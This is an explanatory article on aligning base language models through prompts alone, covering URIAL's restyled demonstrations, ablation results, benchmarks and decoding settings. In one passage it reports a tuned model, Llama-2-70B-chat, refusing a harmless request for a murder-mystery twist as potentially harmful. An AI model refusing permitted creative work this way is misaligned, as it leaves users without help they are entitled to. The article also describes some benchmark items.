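# Choosing and Styling Example Answers to Align Base Language Models Without Training

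## What does it mean to align a base model with examples in its prompt?

In-context alignment is a way to make a language model behave like a chat assistant using only its prompt. A language model is first pre-trained to predict text. Given the start of a web page or a file of code, the model outputs a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the true next token becomes more likely. A model with only this training is called a base model. Assistants such as ChatGPT are base models that have been trained further. In-context alignment skips the further training and places a few example exchanges before the user's question, so that the model is continuing what already reads like a transcript of an assistant answering questions.

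A base model writes one token at a time. Software takes the model's probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. The alternative is to draw tokens at random from these probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how often unlikely ones are picked.

### What a base model does with a bare question

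Nothing in this loop requires the model to answer a question. It often doesn't, and *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) offers a plausible reason. Many web pages list related questions without answers, so more questions are a reasonable continuation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model may repeat the question, add further questions, or drift into background on the subject. Sometimes it does answer, but incoherently or not very helpfully.

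*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a good example of a base model's answer. A user asks for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, lists an increase in the money supply, then the same increase with a lower discount rate, then both again with the increase mentioned twice. Lack of knowledge explains little of this failure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0, compared with 52.1 for Vicuna-13B, a chat assistant that Zheng and colleagues made by training LLaMA-13B further.

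This picture fits the base models of 2023 better than some later ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that all of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models work as chat models with no template around the question. One of the Qwen2.5-Math models averaged 33.1 on five mathematics tests when given the bare question, but 24.2 when the question was in Qwen's own template. The suspected cause is that Qwen2.5-Math's pre-training data included question-and-answer pairs from chat data. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) suggests a similar cause for the behavior of the general Qwen2.5 models, whose pre-training text included question-and-answer pairs written by already tuned Qwen2 models. It also reports that Llama 3 base models lacked the same consistency in their answers. Both explanations are hypotheses, but they are a reason to use the word "base" with caution. The word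 describes a model's stage in its developer's training sequence, and some models at that stage have already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text.

### Tuning the weights or writing a prompt

The usual remedy is alignment tuning. Developers train the base model further on queries paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then often on human preferences between answers, commonly by reinforcement learning. Both stages change the model's weights, and the result is a tuned model such as Llama-2-chat.

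In-context alignment does not change the model's weights. It relies on in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to examples in its prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this at length in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They gave the model some English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, and let it supply the French "simply by predicting what comes next". A prompt with no examples is zero-shot, one with a single example is one-shot, and one with several is few-shot. In their few-shot runs, they used as many examples as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window, typically between 10 and 100.

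A prompt that is to produce an assistant has more in it than pairs of sentences. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, divide it into format, system prompt and examples. The format is the text that separates queries from answers. The system prompt is a general instruction about the role, content or style of the replies, usually at the very beginning. The examples are complete pairs of query and answer, also known as demonstrations. Here is a small invented prompt, sorted by part:

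| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| System prompt | "Below are questions from the public, with replies by a friendly and honest assistant." |
| Format markers | The word QUESTION on its own line before each query; the word ANSWER on its own line before each reply |
| Demonstration | The query "Why does bread go stale?" and the reply "Good question! The starch in a loaf slowly firms up after baking, so the crumb feels dry. A freezer holds this back, while a fridge speeds it up." |
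| The user's own query | "How do I get candle wax off a tablecloth?" |

Software joins these into one string: the system prompt, the demonstration with its markers, the user's query, and finally the word ANSWER. The model will now probably continue with a reply about candle wax, because a reply followed the earlier ANSWER. The new reply will probably also be friendly and a few sentences long, like the one in the demonstration. The model is still predicting text, as it was when it answered a question with more questions.

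After completing a reply, a base model will go on to invent another question, because that is the most likely continuation of such a document. The software therefore cuts the output at a marker. Han ended generation at the next "Question:", at the model's own end-of-text token or after 1,000 tokens, whichever came first. In an example from Huang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B did not stop by itself even with a format that marks the end of each message, and they had to cut off its output. For a conversation of several turns, Lin and colleagues append the earlier turns to the prompt, like another demonstration.

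### How researchers score the answers

A request for a poem or for advice has no single correct answer, so experiments on in-context alignment rely mostly on an LLM judge, a language model that scores each answer or compares it with another. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while pairs of humans agreed on 81%. LLM judges have weaknesses, including a tendency to rate longer answers higher. Most of the results come from three benchmarks.

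**just-eval-instruct** is the work of Lin and colleagues, who assembled 1,000 instructions from existing collections. Of these, 800 are ordinary requests, from everyday advice to code, and 200 are malicious requests or attempts to provoke harmful output. The judge scores six qualities from 1 to 5:

- helpfulness: how well the answer deals with the query
- clarity: whether it is coherent and well organised
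- factuality: whether what it says is true
- depth: how thorough and detailed it is
- engagement: whether it sounds natural and human in conversation
- safety: whether it avoids harmful, biased or unethical content

GPT-4 gives the first five scores on the 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT gives the safety score on the other 200. Both models explain each score briefly. Human annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's explanations, and when people chose between pairs of answers, their choices matched the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time.

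Papers often quote the average of the six scores. Safety makes up a sixth of that average but is measured on different queries by a different judge, so a prompt that only taught a model to refuse malicious requests would raise the average without improving its answers to ordinary queries.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each turn from 1 to 10, and the final score is the mean of all 160, though papers often report the two turns separately. LLaMA-13B, the model from the money-supply list example, scored 2.61, while Vicuna-13B scored 6.39.

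That gap may not be typical of other base models and assistants. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 with no demonstrations, at temperature 0 and with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to recur. It scored 6.61 on first turns, compared with 7.00 when they used URIAL, the prompt that Lin and colleagues had designed for base models. Mistral is a stronger model than LLaMA-13B, so its 6.61 is not directly comparable to LLaMA's 2.61. But Zhao and colleagues also varied Mistral's decoding settings and found that its score without demonstrations depended heavily on them, especially on temperature. Base models' reputation for rambling is therefore partly due to how people sampled from them. Researchers have to hold those settings fixed to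 attribute an improvement to demonstrations.

**AlpacaEval** compares answers instead of grading them. In the version described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads each pair of answers and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. A model that only matches the baseline gets 50%, so a win rate means little unless the baseline is named.

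Dubois and colleagues also built a length-controlled version, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \operatorname{logistic}(\text{model} + \text{length} + \text{instruction})$$

The first term measures the two models' general difference in quality, the second depends on the difference in their answers' lengths, and the third accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero and averaging again gives the corrected win rate. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

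### From few-shot prompting to URIAL

Demonstrations improved GPT-3's accuracy on tasks with short, checkable answers. On the trivia test TriviaQA, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% with no demonstration, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The demonstrations in such a prompt are all instances of the same task. An assistant has no single task, and an example about stale bread contains no information about candle wax. But demonstrations can still share with a new query the situation, in which a person asks and an assistant replies, and the manner of the reply.

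Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, applied the idea to open-ended dialogue at Anthropic. Their prompt contained 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, which two of them wrote without much planning and before they had any tests to tune it against. With this prompt, their models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, behaved as general assistants. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, which Askell and colleagues attributed to the personality the prompt conveyed. The prompt typically lowered small models' performance on language and coding tests but made little difference to large models' performance.

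Two 2023 papers applied the method to openly available base models. In August, Han tested Llama-2-13B on 300 open-ended prompts, using a search program to pick an average of 9.4 demonstrations for each. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 in 78.4% of cases, up from 11.4% without demonstrations. Llama-2-chat, the tuned model of the same size, reached 84.1%. In December, Lin and colleagues published URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a system prompt and three fixed demonstrations with carefully styled answers. It is 671 words long, about a seventh the length of Askell and colleagues' prompt. On just-eval-instruct, some base models with URIAL scored as well as or better than their tuned versions.

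The Allen Institute for AI's project page for URIAL lists four broad options for writing such a prompt: a template with no demonstrations, a few fixed demonstrations with plain answers, demonstrations retrieved for each query, and fixed demonstrations with restyled answers plus a system prompt. For the last three, the writer must also decide how many demonstrations to include, how to order them, and how much effort to spend on making their content correct.

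The model's context window limits these decisions because it has to hold both the demonstrations and the new answer. Llama 2 has a window of 4,096 tokens. Han reserved up to 3,000 of them for demonstrations and skipped any single demonstration longer than 500, so only a handful of long, detailed answers would have fit. A constant prompt also takes less computation than a retrieved set, because software can process it once and reuse the stored result for every user instead of processing new demonstrations for each query.

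## How are the example answers restyled, and how much does it help?

Demonstrations with plain answers can get a base model to answer a query, but Lin and colleagues found that people often disliked the replies, even those without factual errors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote more polite and better organised replies, frequently as lists. The answers in URIAL's demonstrations are rewritten to resemble ChatGPT's in tone and layout.

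### The URIAL prompt

URIAL begins with a system prompt that Lin and colleagues adapted from the one for Llama-2-chat. Its first lines introduce the text below as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and explain the markers that come before queries and answers. The rest tells the assistant to be helpful, respectful and honest, to give well-structured, detailed and engaging answers, and to avoid false or harmful content. It also allows the assistant to decline controversial requests.

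Three demonstrations follow, always in the same order. In the first, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole their money. A plain answer would apologize and refuse in one line. URIAL's version is also short and has no list, but the assistant greets the user and expresses sympathy before refusing. It then suggests talking to someone trusted and, if there has been a crime, going to the authorities. Finally, it warns that violence can have serious consequences for both people and signs off with a friendly phrase.

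In the second demonstration, the user casts the assistant as a detective and asks how to get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. The answer opens with a sentence about keeping interrogations within the law. It then lists six numbered techniques, such as building rapport and staying silent, and briefly explains each. It ends by reminding the user that coercion is illegal and offering further help.

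The third query asks for some common types of renewable energy. Here are a plain answer and a restyled one, both paraphrased, with the restyled answer shortened:

| Part of the answer | Plain version | Restyled version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | None | "Hi there! Of course. These are the kinds of renewable energy you'll come across most:" |
| Body | "Solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal, biomass." | "1. Solar power: Panels turn sunlight into electricity, silently and without fuel. 2. Wind power: Turbines use moving air to drive a generator." Three more items follow in the same form. |
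| Close | None | "All five have drawbacks as well as strengths, but together they could make our energy supply much cleaner. Feel free to ask if you'd like to know more!" |

The items in both lists follow the pattern "[n]. [topic]: [details]", which Lin and colleagues chose as an efficient way to extract information from a base model. This probably works because the most likely text after a number, a topic and a colon is an explanation of the topic, and the most likely text after the explanation is the next number. The pattern therefore keeps prompting the model for more information.

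The restyled answer also contains facts that the plain one lacks, such as how a wind turbine works. A model that imitates it will therefore probably explain more as well as sound friendlier.

One of Lin and colleagues' sample outputs shows the style of the example answers carrying over to a new subject. A user asked for an original twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70B with URIAL greeted the user, listed ten numbered ideas and offered further help. Five of the ideas repeated one sentence, changing only whether the killer was previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 nonetheless gave the answer 5 out of 5 on all five qualities it scored. The tuned model, Llama-2-70B-chat, refused the request as potentially harmful and suggested a scavenger hunt.

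### Scores on Llama-2-7B

Lin and colleagues tested the base model Llama-2-7B on just-eval-instruct with a zero-shot template, with a few plain demonstrations, and with URIAL. They used greedy decoding throughout, with a repetition penalty of 1.1 for base models, so decoding does not explain the differences in results between these prompts. The table includes the tuned model Llama-2-7B-chat for comparison.

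| | Zero-shot | Plain demonstrations | URIAL | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.05 | 3.32 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 3.83 | 4.33 | 4.81 | 4.83 |
| Factuality | 3.14 | 3.56 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Depth | 2.69 | 2.67 | 3.88 | 3.91 |
| Engagement | 3.09 | 3.23 | 4.65 | 4.70 |
| Safety | 1.57 | 1.97 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Average of the six | 2.90 | 3.18 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mean length in words | 162 | 87 | 200 | 247 |

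Plain demonstrations raised the average by only 0.28. Clarity improved most, by half a point, and depth did not improve. The answers also became much shorter, as one would expect from a model continuing a series of short answers.

URIAL raised the average by a further 1.15. Demonstrations retrieved for each query scored between the two, at 3.72. Of the qualities that GPT-4 scored on ordinary queries, engagement and depth improved most over plain demonstrations, by 1.42 and 1.21 points. These are the qualities that a friendly tone and a list of explanations would be most likely to improve.

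An answer of 200 words has more room for detail than one of 87, so some of the improvement in depth may come from the demonstrations being longer, whatever their tone or layout. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the zero-shot answers were nearly twice as long as those produced with plain demonstrations and scored almost exactly the same for depth.

Safety rose the most, from 1.97 to 4.29. On the judge's rubric, 2 means moderately unsafe and 4 means mostly safe, so this is a large change in how the model responds to malicious requests. The 2.32-point increase is about a third of URIAL's total gain over plain demonstrations, which is 6.93 points summed across the six qualities.

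The five qualities other than safety better reflect performance on ordinary queries. Their average score is 3.16 for the zero-shot prompt, 3.42 for plain demonstrations, 4.34 for URIAL and 4.36 for Llama-2-7B-chat. By GPT-4's scoring, URIAL nearly matched the tuned model on ordinary queries, and most of the remaining gap was in safety.

With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than tuning. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, while Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for Llama-2-70B-chat. Lin and colleagues also showed people pairs of answers to 100 queries. People judged most pairs a tie, but when they had a preference, it was more often for URIAL's answer. For Mistral, they preferred URIAL's answer in 20.0% of cases and the tuned model's in 8.9%, with 71.1% ties. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%.

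### How much of the gain comes from style?

URIAL combines restyled answers with a system prompt and a demonstration of how to refuse a harmful request, so comparing it with plain demonstrations does not isolate the effect of style. The system prompt includes instructions to write structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone, so even a gain in engagement could in principle come from the instructions. Safety gains are the most open to another explanation, because the example refusal gives the model an obvious pattern to follow when the next request is harmful.

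A later experiment separates some of these changes. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) scored a base model's answers to a set of queries, added a single demonstration to the prompt, and scored the new answers. They call the average change in score the demonstration's value impact. They measured it for 20 demonstrations on ordinary subjects, then had GPT-4o rewrite the demonstrations' answers to be longer, more human in tone and divided into an introduction, steps and a summary, and measured it again.

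These demonstrations raised the five ordinary qualities by an average of 0.20 points with their original answers and 1.19 points with restyled ones. The difference of about one point is similar to URIAL's 0.92-point advantage over plain demonstrations on the same qualities. The two experiments are too different for this similarity to mean much, but restyling alone can evidently produce a gain of this size, without a system prompt or an example refusal.

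Restyling did very little for safety. The ordinary demonstrations raised safety by 0.08 points before restyling and 0.14 after. Hua and colleagues also tested 20 demonstrations from SORRY-Bench, a dataset for testing whether models refuse unsafe requests. These raised safety by 1.93 points with their original answers and by 2.19 after GPT-4o rewrote those answers to refuse while still offering useful information. Most of the safety gain therefore came from including such an example, and only a little from its style. URIAL's jump in safety probably has the same cause.

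Hua and colleagues chose the demonstrations in this experiment for their highest value impact, so a typical example might respond differently to restyling. Their rewriting also made the answers longer, so the effect of style again can't be fully separated from the effect of content.

The system prompt seems to matter less, at least for ordinary queries. Zhao and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores were about the same with and without it. But MT-Bench does not test responses to malicious requests, so these scores don't measure how much the system prompt contributes to safety.

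URIAL's developers have since made the refusal optional. In URIAL's code repository, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) recommends two versions of the prompt with three demonstrations each, one labeled "safer" and the other described as having no refusal.

### A different set of three examples

URIAL's success doesn't seem to depend on the subjects of its original demonstrations, which were torture, detectives and renewable energy. When Lin and colleagues tried a different set of three restyled demonstrations on Mistral-7B, the average score was 4.64, compared with 4.63 for the original set. No single quality changed by more than 0.03 points, and the model's answers averaged 186 words with both sets.

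This suggests that the subjects of the demonstrations are largely interchangeable as long as the answers keep their style. The result fits the idea that examples help through their style, since neither set had much to do with the subjects of most test queries.

The test was narrow, though, because it used one alternative set, by the same researchers, on one model. Lin and colleagues published no zero-shot or plain-demonstration scores for Mistral-7B on this benchmark, so it is unclear how much the original demonstrations contributed to its 4.63. If Mistral would have scored well with almost any reasonable prompt, swapping the examples could not have changed much. The researchers also don't say whether the new set included a refusal. The steady safety score, 4.92 before and 4.93 after, could come from a refusal example in the new set, the system prompt or Mistral itself.

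Zhao and colleagues drew random sets of three examples from SkillMix, a carefully curated dataset of instructions and answers. These did at least as well on MT-Bench as URIAL's hand-written examples, so URIAL's examples, though good, don't seem to be irreplaceable.

The choice of examples still appears to matter after restyling, even though the two sets in Lin and colleagues' test happened to perform alike. Hua and colleagues restyled randomly picked demonstrations, assembled the best sets they could from them, and compared these with sets built from high-impact demonstrations. The sets built from random picks improved the base model's answers less.

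### Repeats on newer base models

URIAL's results depend heavily on the base model. AI2's repository lists MT-Bench scores for 11 base models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from 3.41 for OLMo-7B to 7.11 for Llama-2-70B. This spread is much larger than any difference Lin and colleagues found between two sets of restyled demonstrations.

Zhao and colleagues compared URIAL with official tuned models on MT-Bench, taking most of the URIAL scores from AI2's repository. They also ran URIAL on the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use for research. Only 8% of just-eval-instruct comes from MT-Bench, so MT-Bench was largely a new test for URIAL.

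| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned model | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned model on first turns for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. It lost to the tuned model in all other rows. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the 70B base model's first-turn score with URIAL rose by only 0.10, while the tuned model's rose by 1.59. The 2023 finding that three demonstrations could match tuning therefore depended partly on which tuned models were available at the time.

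The gain over a bare query was also modest. With URIAL's decoding settings, the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.25 to 6.95, and Mistral-7B-v0.2 gained even less. Llama-2-7B had gained 1.43 points over its zero-shot prompt on just-eval-instruct, which has a scale half as long. Part of the difference comes from safety, where Llama-2-7B improved most. The newer models' higher starting scores may explain some of the rest.

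URIAL was particularly weak on second turns. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because each of its demonstrations contains a single query and answer. The problem shows slightly in Lin and colleagues' own sample conversation, where Llama-2-7B with URIAL helps a user make a Bloody Mary but opens its second and fourth replies with "Hello!" again, as if each query started a new conversation. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three demonstrations to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Mistral-7B-v0.2's rose only from 5.55 to 5.68, the same score it got with no prompt.

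There seems to be no published repeat of URIAL on base models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used three demonstrations, with and without formatting markers, to get answers from the base versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two openly documented model families. It measured how similar different models' answers are, but did not compare the quality of answers with plain and restyled demonstrations. It treated the base models only as a reference point, because the tuned models had answered without demonstrations.

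Some newer base models may have less to gain from restyled examples. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) qualitatively compares a few sample outputs from the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. Qwen3 could already break a task into a coherent numbered list and keep a consistent persona, while Llama 3 often repeated generic definitions or echoed the prompt. Structure and a consistent persona are much of what URIAL's demonstrations supply, so URIAL would probably improve on a bare query less for Qwen3 than it did for Llama-2-7B.

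## Which part of the prompt does the work?

URIAL's prompt has three parts: format markers, a system prompt and demonstrations. To find out which of them a base model needs, Huang and colleagues tested all eight ways of including or omitting each part on the Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 200 queries from just-eval-instruct, 100 ordinary ones and 100 from the safety set. GPT-4o scored the answers, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, who used older judges.

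### Switching the parts on and off

The table gives the average of the six qualities for each version of the prompt.

| Parts in the prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare query) | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Format | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| System prompt | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Demonstrations | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Format and demonstrations | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
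| System prompt and demonstrations | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

Every version with demonstrations scored higher than every version without them. The lowest score with demonstrations was 4.19, from the 7B model, and the highest without them was 3.81, from a model ten times as large.

In this experiment, "format" means only URIAL's Markdown symbols, such as the hash sign before each heading. Prompts without these symbols still had the plain labels "Query:" and "Answer:" if they contained a system prompt or demonstrations. Only the bare query had no labels, so some of the gain in the "Demonstrations" row may come from the labels.

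The three parts also overlap. On the 7B model, demonstrations alone added 2.37 points to the bare query's score, while the format and system prompt together added 1.34. Using all three added 2.28, far less than the sum of those gains. This makes sense because a demonstration already shows the model where an answer goes and what tone it should have, which is much of what the other two parts convey.

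Adding the parts one after another on the 7B model shows which qualities changed at each step:

| | Bare query | Format added | System prompt added | Demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.61 | 2.68 | 3.34 | 4.05 |
| Clarity | 2.38 | 3.77 | 3.87 | 4.36 |
| Factuality | 2.21 | 3.59 | 3.61 | 3.86 |
| Depth | 1.43 | 1.78 | 2.50 | 3.68 |
| Engagement | 1.70 | 2.32 | 3.00 | 4.23 |
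| Safety | 2.12 | 1.47 | 3.19 | 4.97 |

Format markers helped clarity and factuality most, presumably because they got the model to answer the query. They also lowered safety on all three models, because answering a malicious request is more harmful than rambling in response to it. The system prompt more than reversed that loss. Demonstrations then raised depth, engagement and safety by over a point each. Because the parts overlap, adding them in a different order would change how much each one appears to contribute.

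Unlike MT-Bench, this experiment can show whether the system prompt helps with malicious requests. When the 7B model already had demonstrations in plain format, adding the system prompt raised safety from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.25. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The trade-off appeared at 7B and 13B but not at 70B. The safety gain at 7B is large, but some of the helpfulness losses are only 0.04 points, too small to mean much with 100 ordinary queries.

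The odd result in the first table is the 70B model's score of 1.74 with only a system prompt, which is lower than its score with nothing. In 161 of 200 cases, the model started its output with another "Query:", and the software cut the text there, leaving an empty answer. The two smaller models handled the same prompt normally, and adding the Markdown symbols raised the 70B model's score to 3.81. A written description of the conversation is evidently an unreliable way to get a base model to reply. No version with demonstrations failed like this.

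### GPT-4's answers in place of URIAL's

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues kept all three parts but tried a different version of each. They replaced URIAL's system prompt with the one for Llama-2-chat, and the Markdown format with ChatML, which marks the start and end of each message with special tokens. They kept the queries in URIAL's demonstrations but had GPT-4 write new answers. Changing the format or the system prompt never changed the average by more than 0.08 points. Changing the answers changed it by up to 0.47 at 7B, 0.18 at 13B and 0.07 at 70B.

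Each range below covers the four combinations of format and system prompt:

| Base model | With URIAL's answers | With GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.17 to 4.23 | 3.76 to 3.84 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.43 to 4.50 | 4.30 to 4.38 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.80 to 4.83 | 4.81 to 4.87 |

Both sets of answers in this comparison were styled. GPT-4's answer about renewable energy has much the same tone and layout as URIAL's. The important difference is in the reply to the user who wants to torture a friend. The second sentence of URIAL's answer is "However, I cannot assist with that request." GPT-4's answer contains sympathy, a warning against revenge and a recommendation to have a calm conversation, but no explicit refusal.

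Switching the example answers to GPT-4's while keeping URIAL's format and system prompt lowered the 7B model's safety score from 4.97 to 3.50 and the 13B model's from 4.95 to 3.84. On the other five qualities, the 13B model did about equally well with either set of answers, while the 7B model did slightly worse with GPT-4's.

Huang and colleagues then inserted URIAL's refusal sentence into GPT-4's answer. The safety score rose to 3.88 at 7B and 4.36 at 13B, recovering about a quarter of the loss at 7B and almost half at 13B. The cause of the remaining loss is unclear. GPT-4's answer is longer than URIAL's and contains more advice. Even after the insertion, the models' replies to the safety queries were also much longer than with URIAL's answers in the prompt. The 70B model hardly needed the sentence, since it scored 4.92 for safety without it.

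These results suggest that no single set of answers is best for all models. Small models seem to need an explicit refusal they can copy, while the 70B model could apparently infer one from a reply that only discourages the user. GPT-4's answers made the 70B model's responses deeper in all four comparisons, though slightly less engaging. But the 70B model's average scores are all within 0.07 points of each other and close to the maximum of 5, so the advantage of GPT-4's answers is very small.

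Zhao and colleagues tested different examples and also found that their effect depended on the model. They added three examples to URIAL that they had picked for Mistral-7B-v0.2. These also raised the first-turn MT-Bench score of the much larger Mixtral-8x22B from 8.28 to 8.58, but slightly lowered the score of a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, from 5.19 to 5.10.

### Written rules and examples

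Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL's system prompt barely affects MT-Bench scores in a test on one model, Mistral-7B-v0.2. They tried every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations, from none to all, with and without the system prompt, which they call the rules. The demonstrations in their version of URIAL covered renewable energy, a school arithmetic problem and deep-frying a turkey, and none was a refusal. The rules described an assistant that is good at tasks from role-play to coding.

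First-turn scores rose as the number of demonstrations increased. The rules did not noticeably help, even with no demonstrations. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the system prompt considerably improved the 7B and 13B models when there were no demonstrations. The two experiments used different models, rules and queries, and half of Huang and colleagues' queries came from the safety set, where the system prompt helped most. Mistral also did well on a bare query, so the rules had less room to improve its scores.

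The URIAL prompt lowered the scores of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which was already tuned as an assistant. On first turns, the model averaged 7.92 with an empty prompt, 7.80 with the rules alone and 7.58 with the full prompt. On second turns, the full prompt lowered its score from 7.18 to 6.48.

### Decoding settings

Mistral's good score on a bare query depended on how Zhao and colleagues turned its probabilities into text. A language model first gives every possible next token a raw score, $z_i$. The software converts these scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

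$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three candidates have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and 2%, so the top candidate is chosen more often. Temperature 0 is shorthand for greedy decoding.

Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software keeps the smallest group of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, it would keep the first two candidates in the example and drop the third. A top-p of 1 keeps everything.

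The repetition penalty lowers the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared. In the usual implementation, a penalty of 1.15 divides a positive score by 1.15 and multiplies a negative one by 1.15. If the most likely token in the example had already appeared, its score would fall from 2 to about 1.74, and its probability at temperature 1 would fall from 67% to 60%. The penalty is useful with greedy decoding because a base model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating the same text.

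Small chances of a bad token add up over a long answer. If each token had a 1% chance of leading the text astray, a 200-token answer would have only a 13% chance of avoiding this. The model also can't remove a bad token, which becomes part of the text it continues.

URIAL's code uses temperature 0, top-p 1 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. MT-Bench by default varies the temperature by topic and applies no repetition penalty. With URIAL's settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored about 6.5 on first turns when given only the query, and the full prompt added only about half a point.

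Adding URIAL to the prompt removed most of the bare model's sensitivity to temperature and top-p. Almost all combinations then gave similar scores, except temperature 1 with top-p 1, which allows even very unlikely tokens. The tuned model did about equally well with every combination. So part of the benefit of both demonstrations and tuning is that they make a model less sensitive to poorly chosen sampling settings.

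The bare model looks much weaker on AlpacaEval than on MT-Bench. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 2.92% with no example and 11.98% with one random example from SkillMix. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 2.99% and 8.66%. The benchmarks probably differ because an adequate answer can earn a 6 on MT-Bench but will rarely beat GPT-4 Turbo's answer in a direct comparison. Suitable decoding can therefore make a base model's answers passable, but still far from competitive.

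Decoding may also have affected Huang and colleagues' results. They used greedy decoding and mention no repetition penalty, so the bare query may have scored very low partly because the model repeated itself. With URIAL, their Llama-2-7B scored 4.39 on first turns of MT-Bench, compared with 5.75 in AI2's repository. This gap is larger than the effect of most parts of the prompt, and differences in decoding or in the judge could explain it.

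### Instruction data in the pre-training of base models

The suspected reason Qwen2.5 base models answer bare questions is that their pre-training included question-and-answer text. Such text may raise other base models' scores too. Developers now often end pre-training with mid-training, in which the model trains on a smaller selection of high-quality text that can include instructions with answers.

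The clearest evidence comes from AI2, which publishes its training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the mid-training collection for AI2's OLMo 2 models contains 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a set of language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. For the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 5 billion tokens of FLAN in a mid-training mix of 100 billion. The mix also contains step-by-step reasoning written by other companies' models and 1.1 billion tokens from the data AI2 had used for supervised fine-tuning of its Tülu 3 assistants. An OLMo 3 base model has therefore been trained on over a million examples like the three in URIAL's prompt.

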